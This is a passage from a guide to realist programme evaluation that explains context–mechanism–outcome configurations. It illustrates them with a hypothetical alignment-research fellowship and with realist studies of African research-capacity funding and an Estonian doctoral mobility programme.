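Contexts are particularly easy to leave out of a programme theory because designers plan and pay for the resources but usually find the contexts already there.

Suppose a funder starts a fellowship in a city where many alignment researchers already live. Fellows get advice from people outside the programme, hear about jobs before they are advertised and share flats with others in the field, though none of this appears in the budget. The funder then opens a second fellowship in a city with no such community. The stipend and timetable are the same and the mentors are equally good, but fewer of the fellows find research jobs. The *Supplementary Guide* warns that a programme can lose its benefits in this way when nobody understands its causal mechanisms.

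Better data from the original city might not have helped, because all of its fellows lived among alignment researchers. Comparing them with each other could not show that this mattered. Realist evaluators mainly compare subgroups within a programme, so they face this problem whenever everyone in the programme shares a condition. They would need fellows who lacked it, such as people who took part from another country or at a second site.

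Researchers are more likely to know the conditions of a study if they chose them deliberately. The researcher who tested property marking chose isolated villages because burglars there had limited scope to move on to neighbouring areas. The isolation, the publicity and the police visits all made any effect easier to see. A city police force that copied only the marking would have none of these conditions, and burglaries might fall on the marked streets but rise on the next ones.

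### A fellowship at four levels

In a hypothetical example, a foundation pays programmers a salary for a year while they learn alignment research in university departments. It expects the salary to free their time, a supervisor to teach them how to choose and finish a project, and an employer to read the resulting paper and offer them a job. Each step depends on conditions that the foundation has not mentioned.

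Some of these conditions concern the person. A programmer who already cares about alignment will probably spend the year on research, while one who wanted a paid break between jobs may not. But the most committed applicants might have entered the field without help, so the fellowship probably adds most for people who are interested enough to use the year well but less determined. Savings also matter, even though the fellowship pays a salary. If finding a research job afterwards takes four months, a fellow without savings may have to go back to programming in the first month.

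A fellow needs supervision from the host university and protected time, which the department agrees not to fill with other duties. Suppose a fellow has 12 months of funding and her first project takes nine months of full-time work. If the department asks her to teach two days a week, she has three days left for research and needs 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 months. Losing two-fifths of her time therefore leaves her with no paper to show employers when the fellowship ends. A good supervisor might have foreseen this and suggested a smaller project, so good supervision can partly make up for a lack of protected time.

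The last step, getting a job, depends partly on the job market. People in the field disagree about whether alignment research is short of able applicants or of posts. Employers also need enough senior staff to supervise newcomers. An organisation might have money for five junior researchers but only one experienced researcher, who can manage two, so it would not hire the other three however good their papers were.

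This limit can make a fellowship look worse over time. The first group of fellows takes up the supervision that employers can offer, so an equally good second group finds fewer places. An evaluator comparing the two groups might wrongly blame the second group's supervisors. A few years later, some of the first group may be able to manage newcomers, and places open up again. As with the referral centres, the programme has changed the conditions it depends on.

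In the wider field, the important condition is how fast research methods change. If they change quickly, a fellow's paper may rely on a technique that employers have abandoned by the time she finishes. This is a serious problem if employers hire for particular skills, but much less so if they treat the paper as evidence that she can complete a difficult project. Rapid change could also help her, because established researchers' knowledge goes out of date while she has just learned the current methods. An evaluator therefore can't call a fast-moving field a good or bad context without saying which mechanism is involved.

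### When the programme supplies the missing condition

The foundation could respond to most of these conditions, though it controls some much better than others.

| Level | Condition | What the foundation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Prior commitment | Select for it, at the risk of choosing people who would have entered the field anyway |
| Person | Savings | Pay fellows for several months after the fellowship |
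| Host | Supervision | Pay a mentor from outside the university |
| Host | Protected time | Require it in the agreement with the department |
| Job market | Openings | Fund research posts |
| Job market | Employers' capacity to supervise | Train research managers, which takes time |
| Wider field | Speed of change in methods | Favour shorter projects |

If the foundation pays for an outside mentor, it is debatable whether supervision still counts as context. According to the British Medical Research Council's guidance, quoted in *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*, context may include "anything external to the intervention which impedes or strengthens its effects". By this definition, supervision stops being context once the programme provides it.

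Realist evaluators who list the intervention separately would give the same answer. BetterEvaluation notes that some have extended the usual formula to C + I + M = O, where I stands for features of the intervention. Punton and Vogel took this approach in evaluating the aid programme. In one of their claims, called the "eye-opener", the intervention is practical, interactive training, and the context is participants' own motivation and outside pressure to apply the training. If the programme itself had persuaded senior officials to demand better evidence from the trainees, that pressure would have been part of the intervention.

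Context is still part of the explanation when a funder supplies a missing condition. If the foundation pays fellows for four months after the fellowship, the money is a resource, but each fellow's savings are still part of the context. A fellow with no savings can now afford to look for a research job, while one with ample savings may do exactly what she would have done without the money.

The foundation may also wrongly think it has supplied a condition. The agreement can promise protected time, but the head of department may still ask the fellow to teach when a colleague falls ill, and she may find it hard to refuse someone whose reference she will need. An evaluator should therefore record the protected hours she actually had, and treat the department's willingness to honour the agreement as context.

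Shaw and colleagues suggest that the distinction between context and mechanism may ultimately be arbitrary, because a mechanism early in a chain of causes becomes context for the mechanisms that follow. In their own study, a policy that most evaluators would have classed as context expressed an important mechanism early in the chain that led to better results for patients. Similarly, a fellow's trust in her supervisor may start as a response to how he treats her in the first month and by the sixth month become the condition that lets her accept harsh criticism of a draft.

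This seems awkward for realists, who hold that contexts and mechanisms are real, not just labels. Greenhalgh and Manzano answer that trust works both as a context and as a mechanism, and that describing both gives a fuller account of it. Their answer is reasonable if evaluators state which step they are explaining. *TRIPLE C reporting principles for case study evaluations* similarly recommends that researchers specify what they mean by context and how they think it relates to the intervention.

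The distinction between context and intervention has a more practical use, because it separates what a funder paid for from what was already in place. Suppose two fellowships place equally many people in research jobs through equally good supervision. One pays its mentors, and the other relies on professors who supervise fellows unpaid, out of interest. The second looks cheaper, but a funder who copied it at a university without such professors would have to pay mentors or do without them.

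## Configurations: joining context, mechanism and outcome in one claim

A configuration is a single claim about which context allows which mechanism to produce which outcome. Evaluators often call it a CMO configuration, after the initials of its three parts. McEwan, Girling and colleagues (2023), in *‘For Want of a Nail’*, who were evaluating two English services for people who want to die at home, first wrote their claims as statements with "if", "then" and "because". With the programme included, the form is:

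If (context and programme), then (outcome), because (mechanism).

One such claim about a research fellowship might be that if a programmer with no research contacts works for three months alongside researchers who are hiring, she is more likely to get a research job, because they have watched her work and no longer have to guess how good she is. If this is true, a programmer whom the researchers already knew should gain less, and so should one who spent the three months at home. Without the "because" clause, the claim would only link working alongside the researchers to getting a job, for programmers with no contacts, and would not explain why.

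### The "eye-opener" word by word

The best-known worked example comes from Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence, a British aid programme. *Reflections from a Realist Evaluation in Progress* (Punton, Vogel and Lloyd, 2016) describes the first year of the programme's evaluation. One configuration in the paper, the "eye-opener", concerns training for government officials and can be paraphrased in four parts.

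| Part | Content of the claim |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The training is practical and interactive, meets the trainees' needs, and goes to people who can use it directly |
| Context | Something outside the trainees pushes them to apply it, and they already want to use evidence |
| Mechanism | They see that it applies to their own work now, and put it into practice |
| Outcome | They use evidence in their work straight away |

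The first row combines several things the organisers can control. If every successful course was both practical and interactive, the evaluators can't tell whether a practical lecture would have done just as well. They would need a course with only one of the two features.

Whether people can use the training directly in their jobs is the context in a shorter version of this claim. In the full version, it is part of the intervention, because organisers can decide whom to invite. If a ministry nominated the trainees and the organisers had no say, the shorter version would be more accurate.

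The word "already" matters in the second row. If officials became keen on evidence during the course, their keenness would be a result of the training and could not explain why it worked. An evaluator therefore has to find out how keen they were beforehand, perhaps from how they wrote their last policy paper.

The "and" in the same row is uncertain. In a diagram connecting several of their configurations, Punton and colleagues show the eye-opener as requiring trainees to have internal or external motivation. An official who finds the subject dull but whose manager demands evidence in every briefing would be a test case. The training should open her eyes if either kind of motivation is enough, but not if she needs both.

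The mechanism is that trainees see how the training applies to their work. The words "and put it into practice" probably don't belong in the mechanism, because they nearly repeat the outcome. An evaluator who counted the same changed behaviour as both mechanism and outcome would be using it to explain itself. It would be safer to limit the mechanism to what trainees see, and to look for separate evidence of that, such as an official who can name the task that came to mind during the course.

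Finally, the outcome is immediate. An official who first used the training two years later, after a promotion, would need a different explanation.

The team chose not to write a configuration for how training increases knowledge, because that would have meant studying the psychology of learning and because people widely accept that knowledge alone does not change behaviour. They found it helpful to write each configuration as an ordinary sentence and give it a catchy name. The names carry a small risk, because plenty of people call a course an eye-opener out of politeness, and an evaluator could easily mistake the phrase for the mechanism.

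### Adding the intervention or the actor

Some evaluators add a strategy instead of an intervention, which is much the same thing. Others add an actor, the person who responds. In one review of mobile-phone tools for maternal health workers, the context was a clinic with good supervision, the intervention was training with technical support, and the actors were workers who could already use computers. These workers adopted the tools because they felt more capable. In the original form, their computer skills would be part of the context. Listing the actor separately helps evaluators compare how different people respond to the same intervention.

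De Weger, Van Vooren and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Realist Configuration?*, tested whether the form of a configuration matters by rewriting findings from two of their own Dutch studies. In one study, health professionals had set up a cooperative for insurance policyholders without consulting any of them, and afterwards chose five to represent the rest. The five struggled to act independently of the professionals, and most policyholders did not even know they were members. The explanation is the same whether the way the professionals founded the cooperative is labelled as context, as in the original form, or as strategy, as in the version that adds one.

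The team had expected an extra part to make their account of the mechanism shallower. They found that it did not, but it did change what they noticed. When they went back to the cooperative's interviews to look for strategies, they coded only the passages about them, which would have been a poor way to study relations between citizens and professionals. The participants also knew little about strategy, and nobody had asked them about it at the time. So it is better to choose the form of the configuration before collecting data. This advice comes from one team's experience with two studies, but it takes little effort to follow.

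For a funder, the version with an intervention seems the most useful. De Weger and colleagues insist that any version must still show the reader which context triggered which mechanism, and which outcome followed. Many evaluations fail to do this. The team scanned more than 300 self-described realist studies and found that about a third mentioned configurations, but only half of those, or roughly one study in six overall, printed an example.

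### Working back from the outcome

Evaluators usually build a configuration by starting with an outcome and asking what could have produced it, which realists call retroduction. McEwan and colleagues explain it with the proverb in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a horse, then a messenger, then a battle and finally a kingdom. A realist starts with the lost kingdom and works back to the nail, asking at each step how one event produced the next.

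Their own team included clinicians, economists and patient representatives. They first listed every reason they could think of why someone might use or avoid the home-care service, and sorted these into eight areas, including communication. Next they searched the literature, wrote their "if, then, because" statements and turned them into configurations. They kept a working document for each area so that readers could trace each idea to its source.

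For a fellowship, retroduction might start with an alumna who now works at an alignment organisation. Perhaps someone there hired her after reading the paper she wrote as a fellow, which she finished because her mentor stopped her from starting over. Or perhaps she had been emailing the organisation for a year before she applied to the fellowship, and would have got the job anyway. Either explanation would be sufficient, but the evaluator still has to find out which one is true.

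### Testing rival claims

Pawson and Tilley describe the rest of the work as an ordinary scientific cycle, in which the evaluator forms a theory, gathers data, analyses them and revises the theory. The cycle depends on having more than one theory. They list nine things a school breakfast club might do, including feeding children who would otherwise go hungry and giving troublemakers a place to plan their day. They also consider why car crime might fall after cameras go up in a car park. The cameras might help the police catch thieves or scare thieves away. The evaluator can count the arrests that came from the footage and work out how much of the fall they explain. More people might also now be using the car park and noticing what is going on. In that case crime should be lower when cars are coming and going than when the car park is full and nobody is about.

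Another explanation is always possible, so Pawson and Tilley advise evaluators to concentrate on explanations relevant to changes somebody might make to the programme. This is a reasonable limit, but evaluators who adopt it should not claim to have found the only explanation.

The best cases for testing rival explanations are those where they predict different outcomes. Suppose a mentor might help fellows either by teaching them or by lending them a famous name. Fellows whose mentor was both famous and attentive don't help distinguish these explanations, because both predict success. Fellows whose mentor taught well but was unknown are more useful, as are those whose mentor was famous but hardly ever there. Punton and Vogel report that the evaluators of the aid programme chose six of its 12 countries so as to include typical, challenging and favourable cases. A favourable case can be informative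 because, if every condition in the claim is present and the expected outcome doesn't occur, the claim is wrong or incomplete.

Realist interviews also differ from ordinary ones in that the evaluator explains the theory to participants and asks them to correct it. Pawson and Tilley think of this as mutual teaching, in which participants learn the theory and can then say where it does and does not fit their experience.

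Participants may just agree with the theory an evaluator puts to them. Evaluators of an addiction programme in Canada reported that participants rarely disagreed with the model they were shown, possibly out of acquiescence. Punton and colleagues were working in some places where it is rude to contradict an expert, so in the first year they explored their theories through examples of policymaking instead of putting them directly to participants. For later rounds, they considered asking participants to choose between rival configurations. For example, an evaluator might tell a fellow that some people credit the mentor's teaching and others the mentor's reputation, then ask which is closer to what happened to her. This makes it easier for her to be honest, because neither answer is obviously the polite one.

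The aid team entered each account from the interviews as one row in a spreadsheet, with columns for the parts of the configuration, so that each outcome stayed next to its explanation. They could leave other cells blank but always filled in the outcome, and they marked whether the participant had observed it, expected it or only implied it. One interviewee thought that training new recruits worked because the recruits did not have much to do yet and would form good habits. This counted as an expected outcome because the habits had not yet led to anything. Fellows interviewed in the last week of a fellowship will also mostly describe expected outcomes, which are weaker evidence than observed ones.

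### Revising a claim without rescuing it

The aid team started with 19 configurations from their reading and finished three years later with five, having dropped some, merged others and concentrated on those the funder cared about. One claim was about "showcasing", in which a useful new tool wins officials over to evidence. In the third round, the team added a new context to this claim. Showcasing worked when the policy was a high priority or the tool addressed a problem that officials already recognised. Reforms were unpredictable, so projects could rarely tell at the start where these conditions would arise, and those that could change their plans did better. The funder's contracts often prevented such changes by tying work to agreed milestones, a problem that an average score for the programme would not have revealed.

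Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2016), in *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations*, set out what evaluators should publish at this stage. A panel of 35 experts agreed on the 20 items in the standards over three rounds. Evaluators should describe the initial theory, label what they count as context, mechanism and outcome, and show how the data changed the theory. They may report an average outcome, but must also break it down by group and explain the differences. Under the standards, it is inappropriate to recommend running a programme everywhere when it worked only for some people.

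The standards also encourage evaluators to discuss data that seemed to refute the theory until some other feature of the context explained them. This is useful because it brings awkward cases into the open. But there is always some difference between a place where a programme worked and a place where it failed, and an evaluator can make the claim fit every case by adding that difference as a new context. The new version then needs testing on people or places other than those that suggested it. An evaluation with several rounds can do this, but after a single round of interviews the new version is only a guess. Because the standards cover reporting, a report could meet all 20 items and still be wrong.

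### Claims general enough to use elsewhere

Realists aim for what sociologists call middle-range theory, which is general enough to cover several programmes but specific enough that evidence could contradict it. They do so because a claim about one official in Nairobi is of little use in Dhaka, and a claim about everyone is usually empty. Punton and colleagues picture the levels of generality as a ladder. On the bottom rung, an interviewee says that the training would help with a task she is doing now. The eye-opener is on the middle rung and covers similar remarks from several countries. On the top rung is the advice to give the right resources to the right people in the right circumstances, which is too general to dispute or use.

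Pawson's review of "naming and shaming" schemes, which Pawson and Tilley summarise, shows how widely such a theory can apply. He compared five schemes, which publicised the most easily stolen cars, households that had not paid a local tax, the addresses of sex offenders, hospital ratings and pollution from factories. The car index did best, at least at first. In 1992, Ford made six of the seven ranges the index rated high risk, and it quickly improved its cars' security.

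Pawson suggested that the index worked because the company had a reputation to protect, buyers could punish it, the press was interested, people could easily choose another car, and the publisher had authority. The other schemes each had only one or two of these conditions. Five schemes are too few to show which of the five conditions are necessary, so this remains a hypothesis, but it is useful because it can be applied to schemes Pawson never studied. For example, a funder thinking of publishing each fellowship's placement rate could ask whether applicants have other fellowships to choose from and whether they would trust the funder's figures.

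According to Punton and colleagues, when a configuration has survived testing in one programme, practitioners can have some confidence that the same mechanism will work elsewhere, but they still have to check.

### Two common faults, and a rewrite

In *A realist diagnostic workshop*, Pawson and Manzano-Santaella list the failure to investigate contexts, mechanisms and outcomes in configuration as a common shortcoming of realist studies. Renmans et al. (2024) recall that the pair called evaluations that are realist only in name "fake handbags". The usual symptom is a table like this one, which imitates one from a fellowship evaluation.

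| Contexts | Mechanisms | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of research experience | Confidence | Research jobs |
| Attentive mentors | Contacts | Papers |
| Nearby employers | Better judgement | New organisations |

Every entry in the table may be true, but the table doesn't show which entries belong together. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to take one entry from each column, and a reader who wants to copy the programme can't tell which of them the evaluator believes. Pawson and Tilley give beginners a similar grid, which is harmless for collecting ideas but becomes a problem when an evaluator publishes it as a finding.

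Other evaluators join the three parts but word the claim so that no result could contradict it. An invented example is "In supportive contexts, a fellowship may increase engagement for some participants, which can contribute to positive career outcomes." If no fellow gets a job, the evaluator can say the context was not supportive. If only one does, the claim still holds because of "some" and "may". The word "engagement" could refer to almost anything the fellows did.

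A better version links entries from the table. A fellow who has never finished a research project is more likely to submit a paper within six months if her mentor comments on a draft every week than if her mentor reads only the final draft, because she learns from the weekly comments which problems she can safely leave unsolved.

Several results would count against this claim. Similar fellows with distant mentors might submit just as many papers. Fellows with earlier publications might gain just as much from weekly comments, in which case inexperience is not the relevant context. Or the fellows might say that they stopped polishing because of a deadline and that the comments did not affect what they left out. The rewritten claim is narrower and does not cover contacts or employers, which need claims of their own. It is still hedged with "more likely", but a comparison can contradict it.

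The short version of the eye-opener does less well on this test, because one enthusiastic trainee would be enough to make it true that training "can" open people's eyes. In the full version, training opens their eyes whenever the conditions hold.

### When one outcome becomes the next context

A single configuration covers one step, and most programmes need several. Punton and colleagues found that their configurations were linked, so the outcome for individuals could become part of the context for their organisation. In one, support for a respected senior official leads to new procedures, such as a checklist. In another, a checklist with incentives and legal backing reinforces the use of evidence among staff, including people who have never met the official. The result can also feed back, as junior staff who use evidence well set an example for others and may later become senior. The team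 sometimes felt "shackled" by writing these links as straight lines from context to outcome.

Wong and colleagues quote an evaluation of partnerships between researchers and communities. In those partnerships, trust was a context, a mechanism and an outcome, and it helped make later projects possible.

In a fellowship, the finished paper is the outcome in the claim about weekly comments and part of the context in a second claim. The second claim is that an employer who struggles to judge newcomers will offer an interview after seeing a finished paper, because the paper is evidence that the applicant can complete difficult work. The interview leads to a job if the employer has a post and someone to supervise the new hire.

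An invented example shows why the links matter. Suppose 70% of fellows finish a paper, 70% of those get an interview and 70% of those get a job. Then about 34% of fellows (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get a job. If better mentoring raises the share who finish a paper to 90%, the share who get a job rises to 44%, a gain of about 10 points. Now suppose that posts are scarce and only 10% of interviews lead to a job. The same improvement in mentoring raises the share who get a job from 4.9% to 6.3%, a gain of 1.4 points.

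### An invented fellowship with two kinds of fellow

The following example is also invented. A fellowship admits newcomers, who have no contacts in the field, and committed people, who have been trying to enter it for years. The fellowship raises the share of newcomers who find research jobs from 20% to 50%, while 80% of the committed people find jobs with or without it. Two configurations could explain this. If someone has no contacts, the fellowship raises her chance of a job because a mentor can now vouch for her. If she already has contacts, the fellowship doesn't change her chance because someone would have vouched for her anyway.

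| | Newcomers only | Committed people only | Half and half | 80% committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement without the fellowship (%) | 20 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| Placement with the fellowship (%) | 50 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| Effect (percentage points) | 30 | 0 | 15 | 6 |

If half the cohort is committed, placement is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65% with the fellowship and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50% without it, so the effect is 15 points. If 80% are committed, placement with the fellowship rises to 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74%, but placement without it rises to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68%, so the effect falls to 6 points. In a cohort of 100, that is six additional researchers instead of 15. If each place costs the same, each additional researcher costs two and a half times as much.

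In general, if n is the share of newcomers, placement is 80 − 30n and the effect is 30n. The two add up to 80, so changing the mix of fellows to raise one lowers the other by the same amount. A funder who rewarded fellowships for their placement rates would encourage them to admit people who did not need a fellowship. This could happen without any cheating, since selectors naturally like applicants who are obviously going to succeed.

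Alumni records contain only the middle row of the table. A realist evaluator comparing the two groups there would see 80% against 50%, and might well decide that the fellowship works best for committed people. Retroduction could then supply a plausible mechanism for this nonexistent effect, because it is easy to think of reasons why committed people would use a fellowship well. The top row prevents this mistake, as the predicted rates did in Duguid's study of prison education.

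The average effect is also a poor guide to results elsewhere. Suppose the half-and-half fellowship opens in a second city and attracts mostly committed applicants. The average effect drops from 15 points to 6, although the teaching is as good as before and both configurations still hold. A funder who knew the two configurations could have predicted the drop from the application forms.

This calculation holds only if newcomers gain 30 points whatever the mix. If committed fellows help them, a cohort made up only of newcomers might do worse. Suppose newcomers gain 30 points when at least a fifth of the cohort is committed, and only 10 points otherwise. A cohort of newcomers alone then has an effect of 10 points, while one with 80% newcomers has an effect of 0.8 × 30 = 24. In that case the funder should admit some committed fellows, even though the fellowship does not help them find a job, because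 they help the newcomers.

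## Realist studies of research funding and what they found

Realist evaluators have studied a few research funding programmes, mostly for health research in Africa. The most prominent is DELTAS Africa (Developing Excellence in Leadership, Training and Science), which has $100 million from Wellcome, a British research charity, and the British foreign ministry. In its first phase, from 2015 to 2021, it paid 11 consortia to do research together, train young scientists and improve how African institutions support research. According to the Science for Africa Foundation's *DELTAS Africa* page, that phase reached 54 institutions in 24 countries.

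### A large programme with no written mechanism

In *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*, Mutua, Harding and colleagues (2025) set out how DELTAS Africa was supposed to work, so that these theories could then be tested. They began with seven programme documents, including funding proposals and the official theory of change, then added 32 papers on 26 similar initiatives at African universities and interviewed four people who had helped to design the programme.

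The seven documents covered the programme's structure, activities and some of its intended results, but none described a mechanism. A reader could learn that the money would buy equipment and fellowships, but not why either would change what a lecturer or vice-chancellor did. Mutua and colleagues were not surprised, because the programme had not been designed with realist evaluation in mind.

Of the 32 papers, 12 described the "buy-in" of university leaders as important, seven described motivation, and five described researchers who felt empowered. But 13 were commentaries, and none of the 32 connected a context to a mechanism and an outcome. Mutua and colleagues made those connections themselves, relying partly on their own experience of such programmes. That is a reasonable way to write a first theory, but it means the papers are not evidence that the theory is true.

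They ended up with three theories. The first, in short form, is:

> If a university lacks research policies and good facilities but its leaders are committed, and it receives grants, partnerships and advocacy, then it will adopt the policies and improve the facilities, because staff feel motivated, empowered and challenged to improve their research practices.

The policies include protected time for research. The draft of this theory treated leaders' buy-in as part of the mechanism, so the programme was supposed to win them over. After the designers told interviewers that the work could not succeed without leaders' support, Mutua and colleagues moved buy-in to the context.

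The change affects what a funder should do. If buy-in is a mechanism, the funder should try to create it, for example through the regular meetings with vice-chancellors that one of the programme's documents proposed. If buy-in is a context, the funder should choose universities whose leaders are already committed and expect little from the others. The final theory leaves this unresolved, because it still includes advocacy, which the designers said was aimed particularly at university leaders.

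The move also weakened the explanation. University leaders adopt policies, but the theory now explains their decision by the motivation of their staff. It has a similar problem with facilities, since a grant for a laboratory pays for the laboratory whether or not staff feel motivated. Mutua and colleagues argue that new facilities add to research capacity only if they change how staff think and act. They are probably right about whether people use a laboratory well, but the outcome in the theory is only that the facilities improve.

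The interviews also led the team to drop the only harmful outcome. One paper had reported that some departments ran short of teachers when junior staff left for postdoctoral training, so a draft theory predicted that growth in research might strain teaching. The designers disagreed, saying that active researchers teach better and that grant budgets allow for extra staff. Mutua and colleagues thought this was true of large programmes, but that small ones often can't pay for replacements.

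The evaluators would have done better to keep the outcome and add the condition that teaching suffers unless the grant pays someone to do it. The designers had reason to favour the programme, and one of them was describing how grant offices usually draw up a budget. A lecturer who had covered an absent colleague's classes could have told the evaluators whether the money arrived.

### Trained researchers in unsupportive universities

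Most efforts to build research capacity focus on individuals, on the assumption that they will go on to change the institutions they work in. Mutua's 2026 poster, *Using the realist evaluation approach to challenge programme assumptions*, reported a test of this assumption in two DELTAS consortia. The interviewees were the African principal investigators who lead the projects, collaborators, support staff, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and programme staff.

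Access to money and opportunities made researchers feel empowered and inspired. Where university leaders supported them, they published more, won more funding and advanced in their careers. Changes to the university itself needed more than this. Departments gained supervisors and set up research hubs where researchers could spend more time on research than teaching.

Elsewhere the assumption failed. Some researchers had learned to write good grant applications but were poorly paid, had no protected time, and worked in countries whose governments gave research funding a low priority. They ended up frustrated and vulnerable. Mutua concluded that this way of building capacity can work only once a university has at least a basic system of research support.

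Those three conditions probably tend to occur together, so a study of two consortia can't show whether fixing one would be enough. It matters which one is decisive, because a funder can pay for protected time fairly easily but can do little about a national budget.

The finding is awkward for DELTAS Africa, because the programme was partly meant to build the basic support that trained researchers turned out to need. One consortium seems to have provided some of that support more directly. Mutua and colleagues quote a programme document about a university that had no regular postdoctoral posts. The programme paid for some, the project team urged senior managers to make them permanent, and the university later took all the fellows from the first phase onto its staff. The account comes from the consortium itself, so it may be flattering. But the change it describes did not depend on a newly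 inspired lecturer reforming her department, because the funder had paid for the missing post.

### Control over the money

The African Research Initiative for Scientific Excellence (ARISE), funded by the European Commission, gives grants to early-career African researchers, who choose their own research questions and collaborators. *Understanding global health research collaborations* (October 2025) evaluated three ARISE projects, one based in a laboratory, one on policy and one on innovation, drawing on 32 interviews.

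Some grant holders controlled their own money but could not find locally the expertise or equipment they needed. In that context, having funds and being free to choose collaborators gave them a sense of agency, which they used to set up fair partnerships with institutions in richer countries. The lack of local equipment matters here because a grant holder with a good laboratory nearby has much less reason to look for a partner abroad.

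The evaluators recommend giving African researchers more direct funding and more freedom to set priorities. This is plausible, but ARISE gave its grant holders this freedom by design, so the three projects can't show how they would have fared without it. Mutua and colleagues found some evidence on this in the DELTAS literature, where one of their 32 papers reported that African institutions had less say over when and how to spend a grant when a partner in a richer country managed it.

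"Sense of agency" describes a change in the grant holder's mind, but her partners may be responding too. A European professor who wants to stay in a project has good reason to be fair to someone who could take the money elsewhere. If the funder let the grant holder control the budget but named her partner in advance, the professor's place would be safe. If the partnership then turned out less fair than one she could leave, her bargaining power had probably mattered more than her sense of agency.

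The evaluators also report that long acquaintance led to trust, and that committed and renowned collaborators felt responsible for the work. One grant holder went on to a leading role in policy, an outcome that a count of papers and grants would not include. The evaluators attribute it to continued contact with government.

### Whether trained researchers stay

ARISE grant holders also recruit master's and doctoral students. Mutua, Nakidde and Mukumbang (2025), in *Strengthening health research capacity for postgraduate trainees*, studied the students on two of the projects. Their participants were eight students, two grant holders, six collaborators and three programme partners. They called their approach an Indigenous realist evaluation, which means they also asked who held power in the programme and let participants check and edit their interview transcripts.

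The evaluators' initial theory was that students with enough money, equipment and supervision would become established health researchers in Africa, because they would gain the right knowledge and feel supported. The first project was at a research-intensive university in an upper-middle-income country. Students who were already committed to research improved their skills, won funding and moved from master's to doctoral study. Some then took jobs in Europe because there were few openings in their fields at home. The skills and confidence that the funder wanted them to gain had made it easier for them to leave. One student told the evaluators, "The capacity benefits Europe, whose capacity is already established."

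In the second project, in a low-income country, the trainees were already junior members of staff at their university and had full funding and protected time. They published more and advanced in their careers at home. The evaluators attribute this to inspiration, motivation, commitment and empowerment. A simpler explanation is that the trainees had jobs to return to, whatever they thought of the programme. The evaluators could have tested this by looking for a student in the second project who had no post, or for a junior lecturer in one of the scarce fields that drove people out of the first.

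Mutua and colleagues revised their theory of student training by moving supervision and African collaborations from context to intervention, because the programme itself supplies them. They also removed government funding from the context, since ARISE already pays for the training. Neither change was a response to a failed prediction. The theory had predicted that students would become established researchers in Africa. This had not happened, but the researchers kept it as a possible outcome because the study covered only the short term. That is fair, since the students had barely finished, but it means the study could not have contradicted the theory on its most important point.

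When the evaluators raised the loss of graduates with the programme's partners, one replied that there was no "silver bullet" and mentioned other schemes that offer grants to encourage African researchers abroad to return. Evidence from Estonia suggests that such grants may do less than their funders hope.

Estonia has 1.3 million people and an average income of about 60% of the European Union's, so it has much to lose when its scientists emigrate. Its government pays for doctoral study abroad through the Kristjan Jaak scholarship programme. Graduates must apply for a vacancy at an Estonian institution within three years and, if hired, stay for at least three years. In *A Realist Evaluation of a Doctoral Mobility Programme in Estonia*, Kiisler (2020) used documents, interviews, observation and some statistical analysis to find out what made graduates return.

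Kiisler found that start-up and postdoctoral grants did little to bring people back, although they were central to the independence and careers of those who did return. Professional contacts in Estonia helped most reliably. Students who kept in close touch with Estonian colleagues before and during their studies felt that they belonged and would be accepted. Rigid or inconsistent requirements had the opposite effect and made returning less attractive. Kiisler also concluded that fear, shame and guilt are inefficient motivators, which should concern any funder that relies on a contractual duty to return.

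Students who already plan to go home have more reason to keep in touch with colleagues there, so the contacts may partly result from the decision to return rather than cause it. If so, a funder who paid for annual visits home would see less benefit than the interviews suggest. The belonging explanation would be stronger if contacts also made students who left with no firm plans more likely to return.

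Kiisler's last finding, that graduates who did return needed like-minded colleagues and resources before they could change anything, resembles the one from the DELTAS consortia. Similar findings from such different places give some support to the general claim, though both evaluators studied small groups of people funded by the programmes.

### Protected time as a signal

Protected time appears in most of these studies as a matter of hours, but Cooke, Gardois and Booth (2018), in *Uncovering the mechanisms of research capacity development in health and social care*, suggest that it also works in another way. From 214 articles they had collected on building research capacity, they set aside the 116 that reported on particular initiatives and used 36 others that proposed models or theories. They broke each model into statements of the form "if this, then that", looked for responses that recurred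 among individuals, teams, organisations and networks, and arrived at eight programme theories.

| Programme theory | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the sum of the parts | Functional | People achieve together what they could not achieve alone |
| Learning by doing | Functional | People practise research and reflect on it |
| Liberating the talents | Functional | People begin to use skills that had lain dormant |
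| Releasing resources | Functional | Money or other support overcomes people's reluctance |
| Coproducing knowledge | Functional | Researchers and others develop ideas in partnership |
| Feeling that you are making a difference | Symbolic | People see that research has real effects |
| Modelling positive behaviours | Symbolic | People see colleagues benefit from doing research |
| Signalling importance | Symbolic | People conclude that research is a proper part of their job |

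Cooke and colleagues argue that protected time matters as much for showing that the organisation takes research seriously as for freeing people from other duties. They say the same of small grant schemes and writing workshops, whose value as a signal exceeds the money involved. One of their sources describes an American nursing school that went from having no funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to being among the top 20 schools for it. The school's grant-support staff did not help with graduate teaching or conference presentations, which made it clear to everyone that grant applications came first.

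Who pays for protected time should make no difference if it works only by freeing hours, but if it works as a signal, hours that the university gives up itself should do more than the same hours bought by an outside funder. An outside grant could even send the wrong signal. According to another of the 36 papers, when a nurse leaves the ward to do research, colleagues left with more work may resent it and think the project frivolous. The designers of DELTAS Africa thought a similar harm would not arise.

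The symbolic theories fit the realist idea of a mechanism well because they describe what staff conclude from what they see. Some of the functional theories are closer to activities. "Coproducing knowledge", for example, describes what people do together but doesn't explain why a busy doctor would agree to take part.

The eight theories have not yet been tested much. The 36 papers explain how research capacity ought to grow, and many propose a particular model. Cooke and colleagues checked their theories against ten systematic reviews from 2014 to 2017 and found no need to add another. This shows that the list covers what people in the field write about, but not that the theories are correct. Cooke and colleagues say the next step is to compare the theories with studies of actual initiatives, such as the 116 articles they set aside.

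At least one of their "if, then" statements has since found some support. It predicts that if donors build up individuals at the expense of the system, those individuals will leave for better jobs elsewhere, much as some of the ARISE students did.

### How funders choose proposals

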